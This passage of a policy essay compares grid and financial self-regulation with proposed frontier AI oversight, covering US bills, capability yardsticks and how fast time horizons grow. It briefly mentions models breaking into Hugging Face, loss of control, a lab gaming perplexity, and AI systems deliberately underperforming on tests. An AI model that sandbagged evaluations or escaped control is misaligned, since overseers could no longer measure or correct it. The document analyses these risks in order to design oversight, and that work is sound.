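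Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the government would still have to do the checking at first, because there is no established market of private firms that could do it. As these firms develop, the government could approve some of them and gradually hand over the work, while keeping the authority to act itself. This order seems sensible. The lack of an established market is also relevant to Google's plan, which expects established audit firms to start checking developers in the near term.

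### Objections from the other side

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to any regulator that the president controls, including a supervised industry body. He prefers an independent board that writes standards, with auditors who check whether each lab meets them, as in accounting.

The accounting profession set up a committee in 1973 to write international standards. In 2001 it handed this work to a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over appointments to the board but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

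The history supports Gadinis's case for independence from industry more than his case for keeping government at a distance. By his own account, the profession's committee was "a club" for a quarter of a century and changed after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. Producing the independent board took 28 years and pressure from the SEC, a government agency.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that a FINRA for AI would slowly turn into a federal agency. When Congress set up the system for stock exchanges in 1934, the SEC was supposed to stay in the background. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and penalties. Cato accepts that some of this was justified. But an AI body that could keep a model off the market would attract the same demands for federal control, and courts might require it. In a case brought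 by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If every important decision has to wait for a federal agency, an industry body loses much of its speed advantage.

The Cato Institute would therefore split the work among several private bodies. One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. These agencies would know their subjects better than the SEC would. CAISI would decide which models to cover and set a minimum level of testing, and only the government could impose penalties or block a model. But the Cato Institute admits that developers might look for the most lenient body. It also lists loss of control among the risks that worry it but names no agency for that risk, and the right one is not obvious.

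### Three bills in Congress

None of the three main bills on frontier AI in late 2026 would put an industry-run body in charge of the standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills had become law by 4 December.

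| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who sets the requirements | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, since revised | The regulator sets minimum requirements and developers write frameworks (July text) | Emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from three House members | The regulator | Government can block dangerous models |
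| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | The regulator | Developers need approval before release |

The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require a developer to get a licence for each advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

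The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides rule-writing among three parties. Large developers would write their own safety frameworks, as in California. An under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for those frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage. For the very largest developers, a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, and would report at least every six months. These organisations would propose their own tests and methods when applying for a licence.

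This would close much of the gap in California's law. A developer could still weaken its framework, but not below the federal minimum, and a verifier could say the weaker version was inadequate. A separate yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report. The bill's definition of a safety incident also includes losing control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

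The bill's test of adequacy is looser than it appears. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with both weighted by likelihood. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $5 billion, even if a cheap safeguard could halve the risk. The result also depends on the one-in-a-thousand estimate, which nobody has the data to check for an unprecedented disaster.

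Each developer would choose its own verifier, which creates a conflict of interest like the one in credit ratings, where issuers choose the agencies that rate them. To address this, the July text requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the failure and the developer had ignored the warning. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but a weak one if only a rare catastrophe would reveal the inadequacy.

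The under secretary could raise the coverage threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes emergency orders that would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. Developers could challenge an order in court, and violating one could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could no longer improvise with export controls for that purpose.

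The July version would also have stopped states from adding certain obligations of their own, and its summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Leaving stronger state laws in place was one of the requests in the September letter.

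The Senate was working on its own proposals. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported in late September that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a joint bill before the election. In October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write the standards. Government and outside groups would test models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

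### The search for a common yardstick

Any of these regulators would need a way to tell how capable a model is. Thomas and Google both start from the computing power used in training, and both call it a stopgap. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, partly because models soon reach the top score on fixed tests.

At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As The Next Web reported, they suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens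 that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four options. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and keeps changing as models improve, whereas on a test with a top score of 100 per cent, good models' scores eventually get too close to the maximum to distinguish them.

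Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The first point is plausible because prediction is only part of what labs train for. Two models could predict ordinary text equally well even if only one had learned, through reinforcement learning, to carry out a long hacking task. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

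A lab that wants to stay within a limit could also game the measure by making its model look worse. For example, it could blend the model's predictions half and half with random guesses before reporting them. If the model had given each correct token a probability of one half, the blended probability would be about one quarter, and the perplexity would double from 2 to 4 even though the model was just as capable. An outside tester with full access would catch this trick, but might miss subtler changes made during training. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate.

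## Where the grid record carries over to AI and where it does not

A supervised industry body for AI would be structured like those for the grid and finance, but it would start from existing AI frameworks and laws. The table compares these with the solar-storm standards, both as of early December 2026.

| Question | Solar-storm standards | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the severe scenario? | NERC's drafting team, subject to an industry vote and FERC's approval | Each developer, within lists of topics or risks set by law |
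| What triggers action? | 75 amperes per phase for a heating study; a simulated collapse, cascade or break-up for a repair plan | A capability threshold that the developer writes and judges |
| Who holds the data? | Grid companies, but FERC made NERC collect and release current readings | Developers, who decide most of what outsiders see |
| What deadlines apply? | One year for a repair plan, then two or four for the repairs | Safeguards mostly due before release; fixed dates mainly for reports |
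| What can a public authority overrule? | FERC can reject a standard or order a change, but cannot write one | The European Commission can require safeguards or withdraw a model; California has no stated power over a framework's content |
| Who checks compliance? | NERC, six regional bodies and FERC | Mostly the developer and reviewers it hires, with public enforcers behind them |

### The six points in practice

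The grid rules set one severe scenario for every company. In 2013 FERC wrote that companies should not have to assess storms more severe than the benchmark, so NERC's choice of benchmark also limited what they had to study. But it gave critics one number to challenge, and the Los Alamos reviewers could rework it from much the same data. AI developers each choose their own scenarios, so a critic who wins an argument about one framework does not change the others. For example, Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, while OpenAI's no longer covers persuasion.

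People fought over where to set the grid's 75-ampere heating threshold, but it is easy to apply. When PJM found a transformer at just over 74 amperes, nobody could argue that it had reached the threshold. With AI, people can accept the wording of a threshold and still disagree about whether a company has crossed it. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared Anthropic's policy with a METR study of the company and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Crossing the threshold brings extra duties, and under the policy Anthropic decides whether it has done so.

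METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of a developer controlling the evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's reason is better than the one utilities gave for withholding current readings, since rivals could use details of its research. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't weigh those for themselves. METR saw the evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it, whereas FERC could order the release of grid data.

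The grid has to run even when its transformers aren't ready for a solar storm, so a power company that fails its assessment may operate with a known weakness for up to five years. An AI developer can hold a model back until its safeguards work, so "before release" is a stricter deadline than any FERC set, as long as somebody other than the developer decides when the safeguards are good enough. A release deadline doesn't help with models that are still in testing, like some of those that broke into Hugging Face.

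California lacks FERC's power to demand a better rule. FERC's demands cover every grid company at once, whereas the European Commission exercises its power over safeguards one developer at a time.

The evidence from other industries is most useful on compliance. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank RAND, compares rules for protecting systems and data from theft and sabotage in American industries such as chemicals, nuclear power, health care and electricity. Its electricity case is NERC's cybersecurity standards, not the solar-storm ones, but its finding on self-certification is still relevant. The US health department at first relied mainly on health care companies to assess their own protection of patient records, and when it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations. The Defense Department let contractors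 vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic measures such as multifactor authentication. It now requires many of them to get an independent assessment. AI frameworks are vaguer than the fairly specific rules those companies had to follow, so there is little reason to expect self-checking to work better for AI.

### Where the analogy may break

An AI developer can affect the hazard it assesses, while a utility has no effect on solar storms. A developer that underestimates the danger of its next model may build and sell it as a result, and the developer's own estimate determines whether it can go ahead. Letting industry write the standards is therefore riskier for AI, because a lenient threshold can increase the hazard as well as leave people unprotected. But a developer can also remove much of the hazard by not releasing the model. This gives AI rule-makers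 a better remedy than grid rule-makers have, though a body run by developers may be reluctant to use it.

NERC's standards use volts per kilometre and amperes, which let outsiders check its work. AI has no agreed unit, which makes industry drafting riskier because developers can hide a lenient choice in the wording. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete, is perhaps the closest to one. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, about the ratio between the 20 and 8 V/km estimates of the hundred-year storm.

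The gap between tests and ordinary work may be larger still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A rule based on an eight-hour horizon would be very unclear unless it also specified the tasks and the success rate.

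Grid companies can pass prudent compliance costs on to their customers, but AI developers can't count on doing so. NERC's record on winter weather, which involved power plants that compete on price, is therefore a closer precedent for AI than its record on solar storms. Competition makes it riskier to let each developer set its own rules. Its effect on a shared, binding rule is less clear, because every developer would have a reason to want a rule that is cheap to follow, but a careful developer would also have a reason to want its rivals bound by a strict rule.

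**The number of companies.** The solar-storm standard covers hundreds of companies, while an AI body might have a dozen members. Mitch and colleagues expect that having so few developers would allow closer and more tailored oversight. In health care, by contrast, the health department's rules cover more than a million organisations, and the department at one point had only 60 investigators. Having few members makes industry drafting safer because compliance is easier to check, but riskier if the members vote on the standards. With twelve equal votes and a two-thirds rule, any five companies could block a standard. Thomas's plan avoids this by giving the final say to a board with an independent majority.

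An AI system such as GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform in a test, whereas a power transformer heats up the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. This would be a problem for government and industry testers alike, but it makes industry-written standards somewhat riskier because outsiders would need deep access to a model and its training to detect deliberate underperformance, and the developer controls that access.

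Of these five differences, only the small number of companies is a real reason to think industry drafting would be safer for AI than for the grid, and it is also a reason to think the opposite. The grid record is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If self-written rules had weaknesses even when the hazard was natural and measured in physical units, and customers paid the costs, AI rules written the same way will probably have them too.

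### Who should run the rules

Mitch and colleagues found that industry led such systems where one company's weakness could harm its peers, as on the power grid and among firms that handle payment cards. Government led them where a failure could be catastrophic for outsiders, as with nuclear plants and high-risk chemical sites. Frontier AI looks more like the second group, although the attack on Hugging Face shows that one AI company's failure can also hurt another.

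The RAND study sketches four approaches to AI security and rates each one.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government writes and enforces | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Voluntary certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
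| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgements about imagined systems. Mitch and colleagues write that too little performance data is public to establish which of the existing systems gives the best security. None of the four approaches closely resembles NERC. The industry body in the table is voluntary, which explains much of its low rating, while the bodies that Google and Thomas propose would eventually bind every large developer under government supervision. That difference matters because some electricity companies didn't fully follow NERC's standards when compliance was voluntary.

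The RAND study cites a 2019 federal review that found NERC's cybersecurity standards, even with government approval, still fell short of a leading standards organisation's best practice. But guidance written by the government can also fall behind. The Department of Homeland Security had gone more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants no longer found it relevant. The comparison with other industries therefore supports outside enforcement much more clearly than government authorship.

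### How fast the rules would have to move

The grid's solar-storm process takes 175 months from FERC's first order to the last hardware repair. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. FERC took the same length of time, twenty months, to approve the main solar-storm standard.

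If the trend continued, the horizon would grow over t months by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6)

The table applies this to the steps that produced the solar-storm rules.

| Step | Months | Growth in AI time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, pass and file the operating rule | 6 | 3-fold |
| Approve the operating rule | 7 | 4-fold |
| Draft, pass and file the main standard | 20 | 47-fold |
| Approve the main standard | 20 | 47-fold |
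| Correct the clause on deadline extensions | 16 | 22-fold |
| Wait for the first full assessments | 75 | Too far ahead to extrapolate |
| Plan and complete repairs | 60 | Too far ahead to extrapolate |

The figures depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at about 131 days for the period since 2023, which would give 25-fold growth in twenty months instead of 47-fold. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might distort the trend. Naam reports that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Even if horizons on real work doubled only once a year, they would triple in twenty months.

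A longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into more danger, but delay does affect the two fields differently. Solar storms are no stronger now than they were in 2013, so the grid's slow process left people exposed for longer but didn't make the finished standard obsolete. An AI standard developed that slowly could take effect after the models it was written for had left the market.

Some of the grid's steps could be much shorter for AI. NERC and FERC took 13 months for the operating rule and 40 for the main standard. The operating rule demanded little, so a stricter rule might take longer. But an AI body could start from published frameworks, and with a dozen members it would have fewer comments to answer.

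The twenty months that FERC spent on the main standard would be harder to cut, because a quick approval would have come before the Los Alamos review and NERC's correction of its heating papers. FERC opened extra comment periods in August and October 2015, and another in mid-2016 for the corrected papers. But it eventually approved the text that NERC had filed and ordered changes for later. It could have done that in 2015 and gathered evidence while the first version was in force. An AI supervisor could do the same, as long as it kept a firm date for the second version.

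The 75 months before the first full assessments are the easiest part of the grid timeline to shorten for AI, because the leading developers already test their models, whereas utilities had to build network models and find data on old transformers. The time needed to fix problems varies more. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-6 Astra within weeks, but protecting a model from state-backed thieves may require new hardware, new buildings and vetted staff, which will probably take much longer.

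### Five lessons and their limits

**If an industry body writes both the severe scenario and the trigger for action, outsiders should review the two together.** On the grid, raising the heating threshold shortened the list of transformers to study, just as assuming a weaker storm would have. AI has no units for comparing the two, but a reviewer could still ask the drafters to apply a proposed threshold to existing models and publish which ones would cross it and what their developers would then have to do. If PJM's result had been public before the vote on the grid standard, NERC would have had to explain why so few transformers qualified.

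**A public authority should be able to compel companies to release the evidence needed to check a rule.** FERC's order on storm readings made possible the kind of research that later tested NERC's scaling factors against real currents. AI data is more sensitive because it could help competitors or attackers. The supervisor should therefore see everything and the public less, but the developer shouldn't choose what either sees. Other industries publish more than the grid does. The health department lists every breach of patient records that affects more than 500 people, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts its enforcement actions. For AI, Mitch and colleagues suggest a yearly public report on compliance that doesn't name the labs, though there are so few labs that readers could often guess which ones it describes.

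**A company should not be able to extend its own regulatory deadlines.** According to NERC's *Consideration of Issues and Directives*, its drafting team did not require grid companies to seek approval for extensions until FERC objected to self-granted ones. AI frameworks have a similar weakness where they let a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has been careless. The developer could be right about the rival, but someone else should confirm this before the developer relaxes its safeguards.

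The best objection to requiring approval is that it can become a bottleneck. A federal programme that certifies cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used uncertified ones, according to the RAND study. An AI supervisor would need enough staff to answer within days, and a rule for what happens if it doesn't. A developer could benefit from overloading the supervisor if silence counted as approval, and understaffing could block a useful model for months if silence counted as refusal.

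**A supervisor that can identify the faulty words in a rule should be able to correct them itself.** FERC waited sixteen months for a corrected clause on deadline extensions, until 19 March 2020, according to Electric Reliability Law Blog's *FERC Approves Reliability standard TPL-007-4* (2020). A power to amend the clause could have saved it most of that wait.

Such a power would have done much less to resolve FERC's technical doubts. In 2016 FERC was still concerned that heating studies did not have to assume the field direction that drives the most current through a transformer. It could have ordered NERC to change this, but it asked for a study instead. A supervisor that hesitates to order a change will probably hesitate to write one too. A president might also use the power to weaken a good rule. The case for the power is therefore strongest for procedural clauses and weakest for numbers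 that the supervisor lacks the expertise to replace.

**If a rule rests on immature science, it should include a date for its revision.** While FERC was considering the main solar-storm standard, the US Geological Survey called the ground models behind it a "gross simplification" and recommended a built-in process for updates. FERC agreed that the science was changing and ordered NERC to submit a research plan, over NERC's objection that a fixed plan would be inflexible. But FERC set no deadline for finishing the research, and the standard it approved in 2020 kept the same latitude table. For AI, the interval between revisions would have to be much shorter than the grid's five-year assessment cycle, because a test can become useless within months.

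Revision can loosen a rule as well as tighten it, and Anthropic's research threshold has changed twice in 2026. One answer is to let stricter changes take effect at once and make looser ones wait for approval. An AI rule should also stay in force until its replacement is ready, even if both the industry and its critics think it is out of date, rather than lapse automatically on its revision date. The law behind the federal security rules for chemical plants expired in 2023, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce them.
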